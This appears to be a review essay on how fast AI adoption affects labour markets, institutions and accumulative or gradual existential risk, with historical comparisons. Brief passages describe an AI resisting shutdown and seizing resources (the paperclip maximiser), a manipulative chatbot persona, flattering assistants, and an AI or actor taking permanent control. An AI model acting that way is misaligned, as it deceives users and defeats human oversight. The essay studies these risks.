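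*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which firms automate a fixed share of all work along an S-shaped curve, and displaced workers either retrain or give up and leave the labour force for good. The yearly flow of displaced workers peaks at the share of work eventually automated, multiplied by the adoption speed and divided by four. If firms eventually automate 40% of work, and going from 10% to 90% of that total takes 22 years, the flow peaks at 2% of the workforce a year. If it takes five and a half years, the flow peaks at 8%.

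Faster adoption doesn't displace more people in total, but unemployment peaks higher and more workers leave the workforce permanently. Wages for the remaining workers fall at first, as retrained workers crowd into the surviving occupations, then rise above their level under slow adoption because fewer workers are left. So average wages could look healthy in statistics that exclude people who have stopped looking for work.

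Most of this follows from two assumptions. The first is that workers who leave the workforce never return, so permanent exit is an input to Levy Yeyati's model. The second is that workers become more likely to give up as queues lengthen or wages fall, which is why faster adoption does more damage. Without the second assumption, speed would not change the number who leave. For example, if displaced workers found new work at a rate of 40% a year and gave up at a rate of 10%, whatever the length of the queue, a fifth of them would leave under either fast or slow adoption. It is reasonable to assume that long queues discourage workers, but the size of the harm from speed depends on how strongly they respond.

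In the model, a firm that automates early lengthens the retraining queue for workers whom other firms displace, and it doesn't pay for this. Levy Yeyati therefore finds that the market adopts AI faster than is best for society. Greater retraining capacity raises the best speed, so a government that invests in retraining can allow faster adoption. Levy Yeyati's *Too Old to Adjust* (2026) presents a related model in which older workers are less likely than younger ones to complete retraining and more likely to give up. Fast adoption and an ageing workforce together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Ageing countries might therefore reach a breaking point at adoption speeds that younger countries could manage.

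### Changing occupation

These retraining models treat displaced workers as one queue, or at most as two age groups. The occupations open to each worker also matter. An accountant may be able to become a nurse, or only another kind of accountant. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) measures this by reducing about 200 descriptors from an American database of occupations to three scores, for cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill. Workers move more easily between occupations with similar scores.

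Fan then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether AI could carry out each of 19,200 tasks in 862 occupations. The answer was yes for roughly a third. These tasks cluster in cognitively demanding occupations, so the jobs a displaced data analyst could most easily take are often exposed to AI as well. Fan estimates that this clustering reduces the labour market's ability to respond by about a third.

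To study timing, Fan groups the occupations into 15 clusters and uses survey data on how Americans moved between them from 1976 to 2019. People respond weakly to pay in the short run. If one cluster's relative wage rises by 10%, relative moves into it rise by only about 0.7%. The model then tracks changes in demand for workers in exposed occupations relative to others. The market absorbs a shift in demand to the extent that workers move elsewhere, and the rest appears as lower relative wages.

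Automation came gradually over the past four decades, and workers' moves between occupations absorbed about two-thirds of the shifts. In Fan's rapid scenario, AI reaches the same scale by 2030, and the labor market absorbs less than a third of the shifts at first and another third over the next two decades. Changing occupation makes up for about a third of the relative wage loss in this scenario, compared with half under gradual automation.

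Fan assumes the scale and the 2030 date in this scenario rather than forecasting them. As in the simple model, the market eventually absorbs roughly the same proportion at either speed. But the faster change would depress wages in the exposed occupations for a long time, covering most of the remaining career of someone displaced at 45. Fan leaves out workers' decisions to learn new skills, which probably makes the results too pessimistic. On the other hand, the tasks that GPT-4o judged feasible are a low estimate of what AI could do in 2030.

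Fan also assumes that the technology stops advancing once it reaches the scale of past automation. Under recursive self-improvement, further waves would arrive long before the two decades ended. The slow second phase suggests that 36 months is too short an absorption time for changes of occupation. With an absorption time of ten years, annual releases in the first model would build up to 14.9 units instead of 4.8.

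### Waiting for the next generation of workers

Workers have adapted much more readily to some technologies than to others. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares the innovations that transformed American manufacturing after 1900, such as electricity and assembly lines, with information technology after 1980. Employment in the occupations most closely tied to manufacturing grew quickly from 1900 to 1920, and older and younger workers contributed about equally. In the occupations that used information technology most, relative wages rose quickly between 1980 and 2000, but relative employment grew only after 2000, and all of that growth came from younger workers.

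They explain the difference by skill specificity, which is how much the skills a technology needs differ from those people already use elsewhere. Factory tasks in 1900 were fairly similar to what other workers did, but the tasks of computer-intensive occupations in 1980 were not. Experienced workers therefore stayed in their existing occupations in the 1980 case, and the economy's adjustment depended on young people training for the new ones.

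The model reproduces both transitions by varying only how readily existing workers move when relative wages change. For information technology, this mobility is set to zero because older workers had not moved. The model therefore assumes that older workers stay put, but it also reproduces the early rise in wages and the late rise in employment. Making existing workers much more mobile cuts the welfare loss from the slow transition by a third. Two episodes are too few to establish a general law, and the data cover only men.

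If AI resembles information technology in this respect, absorption could be very slow. With forty-year careers and steady retirement, replacing half the workforce takes twenty years. The model also assumes that each new generation of workers chooses its skills knowing how relative wages will develop. A student who starts a four-year degree in 2026 doesn't know this, and if new generations of AI change which skills are valuable every year or two, training the young may not close the gap.

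*Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity across Generations*, an earlier version of the work, concludes more hopefully that early data give too pessimistic a picture, because they show the costs to older workers before the young have responded. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from the first few years of a single innovation. It is less reassuring about a sequence of innovations, in which each new cohort may find that demand has shifted away from the skills it trained for.

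All of these results are sensitive to the speed of adjustment the modeller assumes. Outside AI, for example, lower labour mobility leads to substantially higher transitional unemployment in every scenario and for every skill group in *Labour reallocation and production-network recomposition in the green transition* (2026). An absorption time chosen for convenience can therefore predetermine a model's result.

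### Markets that collapse or spiral

In the models so far, society adjusts slowly but steadily. The adjustment is less smooth in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), which simulates 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers interacting over 200 periods. AI produces content at almost no cost, up to a certain quality. Human creators can carry on as before, learn new skills, adopt AI or leave, and they find out by trial and error which choice pays. The large volume of AI content also makes good work harder to find.

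The market collapses for a time and then partly recovers. Creators lose income faster than they can change their skills, and those who compete with AI on technical execution drop out. Those who remain move towards work that depends on meaning and intent. Mid-quality work disappears, leaving cheap AI content at the bottom of the range and expensive human work at the top.

Zhang and Zhang tuned the parameters until some human creators survived and others did not, so partial survival is not a finding. The temporary collapse is more informative, although it depends on how quickly they let creators learn. Their conclusion about welfare also depends on how much they assume consumers mind the flood of content. If consumers mind only a little, more AI is always better, but if they mind a great deal, expanding AI eventually makes them worse off.

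Their theory of the market assumes that AI has a fixed quality ceiling, and the creators who survive do so by producing work above it. Each round of self-improvement would raise that ceiling. A creator who had just learned to work above one model's ceiling might have to start again with the next, and the recovery could be followed by another collapse.

In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Chen (2026) considers an economy-wide feedback loop. Firms replace workers with AI, so wage income falls. Wage earners spend a larger share of their income than owners of capital do, so demand for goods falls too. Firms with weaker sales then cut costs by replacing more workers. The loop is stronger because the top fifth of American earners account for an estimated 47–65% of consumer spending, and many of them do the white-collar work that AI can most easily take over. New kinds of work counteract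 the loop.

Chen derives three possible outcomes for labour's share of income. New work may appear fast enough to keep the share from falling. The share may decline and settle at a lower level. Or, if AI capability grows faster than a critical rate, the decline may reinforce itself until the share reaches zero, unless the government intervenes. In this third case, a smooth rise in capability would cause an economic crisis.

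Chen calls the exercise "a stress test, not a forecast", and the critical rate is its least secure part. Chen assumes that each further gain in AI capability creates less new work than the last, which favours displacement. A labour share of zero is also hard to reconcile with Chen's central estimate that AI would take over about 48% of tasks. In the stability condition as printed, a stronger displacement response makes the economy more stable, which is the reverse of the claim it should support. The loop is plausible, but the model does not establish how fast AI would have to improve to set it off.

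Despite these problems, Chen is right that firms can reduce their use of labour by leaving vacancies unfilled before they dismiss anyone. A job that a firm never advertises does not show up in unemployment claims, so the strain could build for some time while the usual indicators look normal.

### Effects of speed itself

Economic models mostly cover jobs, wages and spending. Cunningham and colleagues list wider effects that they attribute to the speed of AI progress rather than the level it finally reaches. Adjustment costs may rise with speed, for example in labour markets, as some economists argue happened when Chinese imports grew rapidly. Regulators, courts and democratic procedures might lag behind. Meanwhile, political elites could gain a temporary surge of power and use it to take control of institutions.

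Faster progress also widens small leads. If two companies are six months apart and progress becomes ten times as fast, the gap between their systems equals five years of progress at the old pace. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments. A single "unit of disruption" for all of society is also misleading if narrow skills improve faster than broad ones, because one profession might face ten upheavals while another faces none.

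Their last concern is that sudden gains would leave less time to guard against misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate any of these effects, so they remain hypotheses. Some of the effects also do not fit the idea of an absorption time. A labour market may take ten or twenty years to recover from a surge in unemployment, but a government that has used a brief advantage to abolish fair elections has no reason to give that advantage up, so half of that disruption might never disappear.

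### Could AI speed up the adjustment?

AI might also help people adjust to AI. It could teach displaced workers, rewrite old software for new systems, or help regulators read large amounts of evidence. In Levy Yeyati's model, better teaching would increase the capacity for retraining. In Adão and colleagues' model, older workers might no longer be stuck in their occupations if AI made unfamiliar skills easier to learn. Most of the models hold the speed of adjustment fixed while AI improves. Chen's model partly allows for this help, since more capable AI creates more new work, though with diminishing returns.

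The first model can be used to estimate how much help society would need to absorb faster releases. In this model, the long-run stock depends on the ratio between the generation time and the absorption time. If releases speed up from every 36 months to every 6, and the absorption time also falls from 36 months to 6, the stock stays at 2.0 units. If AI only halves the absorption time, to 18 months, the stock rises to 4.8 units, the same as with yearly releases and no help from AI.

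Institutions can also skip generations. A hospital might ignore two yearly releases and adapt only to the third. If that takes no more effort than adapting to a single release, the hospital's long-run stock is 2.0 units instead of 4.8. Changing from one AI model to another can take little effort, because most of the change happens on the supplier's computers. This is a serious objection to counting every generation as a full unit, though it applies best to tools that an institution chooses for itself. A school can decline to buy the latest chatbot, but its pupils may still use it for homework.

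Amdahl's law implies that the slowest steps would limit how much AI could help. AI can draft a new law in minutes, but courts may take years to settle what the law means. If such waiting makes up half of the 36 months and AI eliminates the rest, the absorption time would still be 18 months. With a new generation every six months, 4.8 units of disruption would remain after each release.

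## Arguments that small disruptions add up to lasting harm

In the models above, most disruption fades if society gets enough time. Some researchers argue that certain effects of AI would not fade, and that together they could do permanent damage even if none looked especially dangerous when it happened. The worst outcome they consider is an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's prospects.

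In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two routes to existential catastrophe. According to the decisive hypothesis, superintelligent AI could cause "abrupt large-scale events" that wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The standard example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might kill people to stop them from switching it off, and seize factories and power stations because more resources help with almost any goal. According to the accumulative hypothesis, "smaller, lower-severity disruptions" build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. These disruptions include disinformation, surveillance and job losses, which most writers treat as social problems separate from threats to human survival.

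Kasirzadeh breaks the accumulative route into steps. A disturbance begins in one place, for example when a faulty AI model gives wrong answers. It spreads to other systems that depend on the model. The effects compound because those systems build on the wrong answers and may feed errors back to the model. Eventually the whole network reaches a threshold and collapses.

An electricity grid shows how this could work. Suppose five power lines each carry 80 units and can carry at most 100. If one fails, the other four have to carry 100 each, which is just within their limit. Now suppose demand rises gradually until each line carries 85. If one fails, the others have to carry about 106 each, so they fail too. The rising demand caused no noticeable damage, and the fault that started the blackout was no bigger than the one the grid could withstand before. The accumulative hypothesis likewise describes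 a slow build-up followed by a sudden break.

### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment about the year 2040. In this scenario, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals control networks of hacked household appliances, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

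Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Unstable financial markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have made them distrust one another and the authorities, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also start to fail. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

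The compounding is plausible, since a government that nobody trusts would find it harder to organise a response to a blackout. But an attack on three continents is not a small disturbance, and it would be a disaster even for a healthy society. Showing that the earlier damage mattered would require comparing the effects of the same attack on a healthy society and on a weakened one, as in the example of the same fault hitting power lines at 80 units and at 85. Kasirzadeh does not make this comparison and leaves simulations of the process to future research.

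The step from disaster to permanent collapse is even weaker. Civilisations have collapsed before, and humanity recovered. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread, but it doesn't show that recovery would fail. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that every step in such a sequence needs its own evidence. If each of the five steps (the disturbance, its spread, the compounding, the collapse and the failure to recover) had an 80% chance once the previous one had happened, the whole sequence would have about a 33% chance. At 50% each, it would have about a 3% chance.

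Critics might also object that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason for better monitoring. She proposes a network of regulators who share data about different sectors, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Preventing a decisive catastrophe would call for more centralised control, like the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. Monitoring would certainly help, but nobody knows how much strain public trust can take before it fails, whereas engineers know the limit for a power line.

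### Losing influence without a crisis

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that needs no triggering event. They begin with why institutions serve people. People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking and boycotting. Institutions also depend on people, because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than the deliberate influence, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

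Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, firms that keep employing people will lose business to firms that don't. The expectation of automation can speed this up. Students avoid professions they expect AI to take over, employers stop training beginners, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more attractive. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first, then collapse before AI has automated every task. Rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that workers were safe.

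Governments could also come to need people less. Some states that live on oil revenue can ignore their citizens because they depend little on taxing them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. It might also automate its police and army, which would remove an old check on rulers, since human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas used to need human followers to spread, and an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI can now produce and spread ideas itself. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative persona called Sydney. Conversations that users posted online became training data for later models, and other companies' models can now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues consider the harm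 small, but the persona survived partly because machines reproduce it easily.

These changes can reinforce one another, and an attempt to repair one institution may weaken people's control over another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone a generous income. This solves poverty, but citizens now depend on the government for their income, and the government no longer relies on their taxes. Similarly, letting the state regulate AI-generated culture would protect citizens from manipulation but also give officials more control over what people read.

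Unlike in the models of absorption, harm here can accumulate even when each change is fully absorbed. A firm that has replaced its staff and reorganised itself around AI has absorbed the change completely, and its former employees may all live comfortably. Yet they have lost the power to strike, and waiting longer will not restore it. Slower progress would help only if people used the extra time to choose another course.

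Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. The argument that people would lose influence is much stronger than the argument that they would starve, because starvation would also require governments to fail to protect even a small share of a vastly larger economy for people.

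### Would everyone lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique written as rough notes, accepts much of this account for ordinary citizens but not for the people at the top. Even if wages disappear, the owners of the machines still receive the income. A government could also tax any AI wages at more than 50%. Only a few dozen people lead the American and Chinese governments and the largest AI companies. If their AI advisers are honest, these people will know they are about to lose control and can agree to stop. The critic guesses that, with reliable AI, the disempowerment of all humans is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

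However, ownership offers limited security. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on shares has nothing to fall back on if the state stops protecting those shares. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocrats, who were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. British tax collectors still work in the King's name, although the King no longer decides what they collect. The Crown's loss of power was not entirely gradual, though, since Charles I and James II lost their thrones in open conflicts with Parliament.

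The critic tries to strengthen the argument by describing how owners might lose control despite good advice. In this scenario, about twenty AI companies compete, and customers come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. Cautious owners use AI less, so their wealth grows more slowly. Suppose they begin with half of all capital and earn 10% a year, while reckless owners earn 30%. After ten years, the cautious owners have done nothing foolish and feel prosperous, since they are 2.6 times as rich as before, but their share of capital has fallen to 16%.

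It matters little to most people whether they lose power to machines or to a few dozen executives. The critic agrees that the economic process could concentrate power without anyone setting out to seize it. If the objection is right, fewer people would be disempowered, but much of the case for cumulative harm still holds.

A stronger objection is that a slow problem gives people time to solve it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will understand gradual disempowerment much better once it begins, and will have powerful AI to help them respond. This is a good reason not to design detailed solutions today. But delay is safe only if people recognise the problem while they still have the leverage to fix it, and they may be losing that leverage in the meantime. Suppose a general strike could stop 60% of production today, and automation lowers that figure by five percentage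 points a year. A strike could still stop 40% of production after four years, but none after twelve.

The economist Tyler Cowen asks in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) when humans were ever in control. One person has almost no bargaining power against the rest of society, but other people rarely unite against that person. Cowen sees no reason to expect AI systems to unite against humans either, least of all across China and the United States, and he expects "checks and balances forever".

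His doubts about collusion weaken the case for a coordinated takeover, but they matter less here because thousands of rival firms could each replace their staff without any agreement among them. His question about control is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that today's institutions serve people fairly well, and nobody can tell how much influence people are losing without a measure of how much they have now. One measure Kulveit and colleagues propose is the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

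### A single decisive event

In work from 2020 that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are bad only in total. This distinction is partly a matter of wording, because a slow loss of influence could also have a last day on which people could still reverse it. That day would be decisive even if nobody noticed it, so a decisive event need not be sudden. Ord himself described climate change as a gradual process made up of many small effects, unlike the abrupt arrival of nuclear weapons.

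According to the argument from a sudden lead, if AI progress is faster than exponential, a small head start grows even when everyone follows the same path. Suppose two companies follow the fastest curve in the earlier table of growth rates, one starting three months after the other. The leader's AI is 1.3 times as capable as the follower's when the follower starts, 1.6 times as capable one year after the leader began, and 12 times as capable 1.9 years after it began. With exponential growth, the ratio would have stayed at 1.3. The leader, whether a company, a government or an AI system, might use its temporary advantage to take control permanently.

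In that case, years of smaller disruptions might make little difference to the outcome. However, the lead lasts only while others cannot copy the technology, and Cowen pointed out in early 2025 that people were already cloning the Chinese model DeepSeek for very little money. Earlier disruptions could also affect whether anyone stops the leader. A country with a trusted legislature and an independent army is harder to take over than one that has lost both, so a sudden seizure of power may depend on a long decline beforehand.

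### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect many separate problems, some of which would arrive before superintelligent AI that is aligned with human interests. They argue against an "all or nothing" view of AI, which holds that everything depends on whether people can align superintelligent AI, because aligned AI would solve all the remaining problems.

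One thought experiment squeezes the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. People walk on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". The compression matters because people would still think, argue and sleep at the normal speed. If every human activity sped up equally, only the dates would change. The effect would be the same as if technology advanced at its usual pace while everyone was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

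MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a decade is more likely than not, because AI could greatly increase the world's research effort. They calculate that total effort would have to grow 600-fold over the ten years, since extra effort brings diminishing returns. In their conservative scenario, AI's total research effort first matches that of human researchers and then grows fivefold a year, which multiplies it about ten million times in a decade. That would be more than enough even if slow experiments raised the requirement to 10,000-fold.

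The calculation depends on AI being able to replace human researchers, and the average pace could be misleading. Mathematics and computer science might advance by several centuries while clinical trials slow medicine. An average of a hundred years of progress would then disrupt daily life much less than the twentieth century did.

Still, even an uneven decade could bring new weapons, automated armies, disputes over resources in space, and AI systems that might deserve rights. Suppose a century normally brings 20 decisions of this importance, and governments need three years to settle each. A new one then arrives every five years, after the last has been settled. If the same 20 arrive within a decade, a new one comes every six months, and six are under way at any time. Unsettled decisions would accumulate, though any one of them could still be decisive by itself.

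Some opportunities to act would also close early. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse think countries could agree to share power once AI matches human abilities, but only if they do so before the intelligence explosion begins. Countries have more reason to sign while none of them knows who will win. Societies normally fix problems by trial and error, but a government that missed its chance to sign such an agreement could not simply try again. Reforms to slow institutions would also have to begin before the explosion.

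### The role of self-improvement

None of these arguments strictly requires self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress. Kasirzadeh's scenario involves many AI systems with different weaknesses, and some of the technologies in it, such as deepfakes and spyware, already exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse exclude self-reinforcing improvement of AI software from their conservative scenario. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI eventually becomes better value than people in almost every role, but decades of human research could produce such AI.

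The process could begin before AI can replace anyone completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams produce more but reflect human values less faithfully, important work could gradually move away from what people want while people are still employed to do it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenarios of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that both depend on AI improving without interruption. If progress stopped while firms still needed people to check AI's work, those people would keep some bargaining power, and laws and customs could catch up, as they would after a discrete shock.

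Self-improvement makes such a halt less likely, because AI could supply the research effort that human laboratories run short of. It also leaves less time between changes. In the strike example, if automation advanced by 15 percentage points a year instead of five, the public would lose all its leverage after four years instead of twelve. AI research also depends on people, who can now refuse to work on a dangerous model or resign in protest. If AI could build its successors alone, a company could carry on without those researchers. It would be harder to go back if other professionals also lost their skills once AI did their work.

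### Would these changes come anyway?

Robin Hanson, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2008, writes in *AI is Acceleration*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that people's objections to AI are mostly "issues they have with the future, even without AI". For example, wages have risen because wealth has grown faster than the population. Hanson expects this to end once someone finds a faster way to produce workers, and AI workers are easy to copy. Since they also cost less to run than a person needs to live on, human wages would fall below subsistence. Similarly, descendants have always changed their ancestors' values and eventually won most conflicts with them, and Hanson counts AI systems among our descendants.

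This is a useful correction to any argument that compares AI with a future in which human values and institutions stay as they are, since culture would drift without AI too. But Hanson goes too far when he concludes that there is less point in thinking about AI in particular. In the earlier example of automating half of knowledge work, unabsorbed disruption peaked about three times as high when the change took four years as when it took twenty. Hanson's own advice that people should insure themselves against sudden job loss makes sense only if timing matters.

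The argument is also weaker for changes that nobody can reverse. A society that would lose control of its institutions in 300 years has ten generations to notice and change course. If AI causes the same loss in 30 years, the society may not have time to do so.

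## Historical evidence from earlier technologies and institutions

It is easier to study how long past societies took to notice and respond to change than to predict how long a future one will need. Earlier technologies also left skills, jobs and laws poorly suited to new conditions, and the results are sometimes well documented. Some technologies spread slowly, then had most of their effect quickly. Other disruptions ended within a few years, but many of the people affected never recovered.

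### Electric factories

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet at the turn of the century, according to the newsletter post *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. The post draws on *The Dynamo and the Computer* by the economic historian David (1990), who was trying to explain why a wave of inventions in electronics had so far done little for measured productivity.

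Factories were slow to benefit from electricity partly because their buildings were designed for steam. According to History News Network, a steam-powered factory had a single huge engine, with the floors stacked around it and every machine run from drive belts that all moved at the same speed. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor changed little. The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor, because the owner could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. But that often required a new building, and a firm with a sound steam factory had little reason to abandon it.

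Productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated markedly only after the First World War. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute this to a new kind of factory organised around electric power, which saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour. Electricity spread gradually, but its main effect on industry came fairly abruptly, nearly four decades after the first generating stations. The war changed much else in American industry, so it is hard to say how much of the surge was due to electricity. Still, anyone who judged electricity in 1900 by its effects so far would have badly underestimated its later effect on industry.

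The way people check each other's work, like the layout of a factory, could take years to change, even in a firm that already runs on software.

### The end of the telephone operator

Telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born working women did this job, and AT&T, the dominant telephone company, hired no Black operators until after 1940. The work became harder as the network grew, because each new subscriber could be connected to every existing one. A network of 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible pairs, and one of 10,000 has about 50 million.

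Automatic telephone switches had existed since the early 1890s, but AT&T thought them no better than operators until the late 1910s. By then the technology had improved and manual switching had become more expensive. After that, the share of AT&T's telephones with dials rose to 32% in 1930 and 60% in 1940, but the last exchange changed over only in 1978.

In any one town, the change from manual to mechanical telephone switching took a few minutes. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, didn't switch until March 1939. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses such differences in timing to measure the effects, comparing census records for 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. The number of young women working as telephone operators fell immediately by 50% to 80%, which removed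 nearly 2% of all the jobs that young, white, American-born women held in those cities.

Women who came of age afterwards were as likely to have a job as those who came of age before. More of them became typists and secretaries, and some took lower-paid work in restaurants. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers invented new uses for newly available workers. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

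Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross followed more than 27,000 of them from one census to the next, using family trees their descendants had put online. Ten years later, operators who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working if their city had automated. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, the typical pay of their occupation had fallen by 5% for those from cities that had automated and risen by 8% for those from other cities. A government survey of 78 displaced operators gives some idea of the first year. Of these women, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work elsewhere, often after a spell of unemployment and at lower wages.

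Each town adjusted to automatic telephone switching within about a decade, mostly because women who had never been operators found other work. The change took sixty years to spread across the country. If every exchange had switched in 1930, most of the roughly 180,000 operators would have been looking for work at the same time. AI companies can release a new model across the whole country on the same day.

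Feigenbaum and Gross see more reason for hope. They point out that operators lost their jobs more abruptly than most workers threatened by automation today, and that local economies coped anyway. But they also note that automating telephone switching affected a relatively small share of all jobs. Automatic switching replaced one task and didn't affect typing, whereas an AI system that can answer telephones can probably also write letters. Fan's finding that the jobs exposed to AI cluster together suggests that displaced workers would have fewer other jobs to move into.

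### British wages in the Industrial Revolution

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English factory owners growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, argues that Engels was largely right about the decades before he wrote, and that the pattern then changed. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen's growth rates for shorter periods show when wages stalled.

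| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wages, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

On these figures, output per worker rose by about a fifth in the thirty years after 1800, while the average wage did not rise. Allen argues that the new technology needed a great deal of capital, which pushed up the profit rate. The share of profits in national income rose from about 20% to over 40%. Owners invested much of their profits, and once the stock of machines and buildings had caught up with the technology, wages began to rise with output.

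Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the comparison with newer output estimates, and most of the early gap disappeared. From 1770 to 1820, output per worker rose by only 15.9% and real earnings by 11.6%. A larger gap opened after 1820 but had narrowed again by 1850. Crafts also disputes that labour's share of national income fell. Calculating that share means comparing wages with the prices of what the country produces, not the prices of what workers buy. The two sets of prices diverged because Britain's cotton cloth was quickly getting cheaper. Crafts puts labour's share at 55.8% in 1800 and 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44.4%.

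Population growth also affected wages. Britain's population was growing by more than 1% a year, about twice the rate the older economy could have supported without wages falling. Crafts estimates that in that older economy the extra people would have cut wages by about a quarter, so even a small rise was "quite a good outcome".

Allen and Crafts agree that British workers' living standards improved very slowly for about half a century, but disagree about whether workers missed out on rapid progress or progress itself was slow. Two recent estimates by other historians put the rise in real earnings between 1780 and 1840 at 35% and 46.5%. These would further weaken the case for a pause in wage growth, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them. I would not put much weight on this example. It shows that an economy can be transformed without a sudden shock while a generation of workers gains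 little, but we can't use it to measure how long people take to absorb one technology, because new ones kept arriving, including water-powered spinning, steam engines and railways.

### American towns and Chinese imports

The growth of Chinese exports, a change in trade rather than technology, is the best-measured example of a bounded shock to many local economies. China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015. The pressure on American manufacturers grew fastest after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and stopped growing around 2010. The pressure persisted, but workers and towns had nearly a decade to adjust before the pandemic.

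Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, studied 722 local labour markets. They measured each one's exposure by the growth of Chinese imports in every industry, weighted by that industry's share of local jobs. A boom in American demand could also raise imports, so they isolated China's part using its exports of the same goods to eight other rich countries. Over the period to 2019, import competition lowered the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points. About 86% of that loss showed up as lower overall employment. Factory jobs kept disappearing in exposed areas well after the import surge had ended.

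Later work that follows individual people complicates this picture. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) found that after 2010 the areas exposed to import competition more than regained the jobs they had lost. A National Bureau of Economic Research digest, *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition*, reports that by 2019 the effect on total employment was a gain of 2 percentage points. But young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs filled almost all the new posts, many of which were in low-paying services such as shops and restaurants. Autor and colleagues report that the former factory workers mostly stayed where they were and did not fully recover their earnings.

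A place can gain jobs while its employment rate falls if its population grows faster than its number of jobs. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults and 700 of them work. If it later has 1,100 adults and 720 workers, it has gained 20 jobs, but its employment rate has fallen from 70% to about 65%.

The damage also spread beyond the labour market. Exposed areas had lower tax revenues, more child poverty and more deaths related to drugs and alcohol. Less revenue meant worse public services, which may have made these areas less attractive to new employers. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis depends on this kind of compounding, though here it happened on a far smaller scale and did not end in a national collapse. The estimates only compare areas with one another, and the country as a whole probably gained slightly from the trade.

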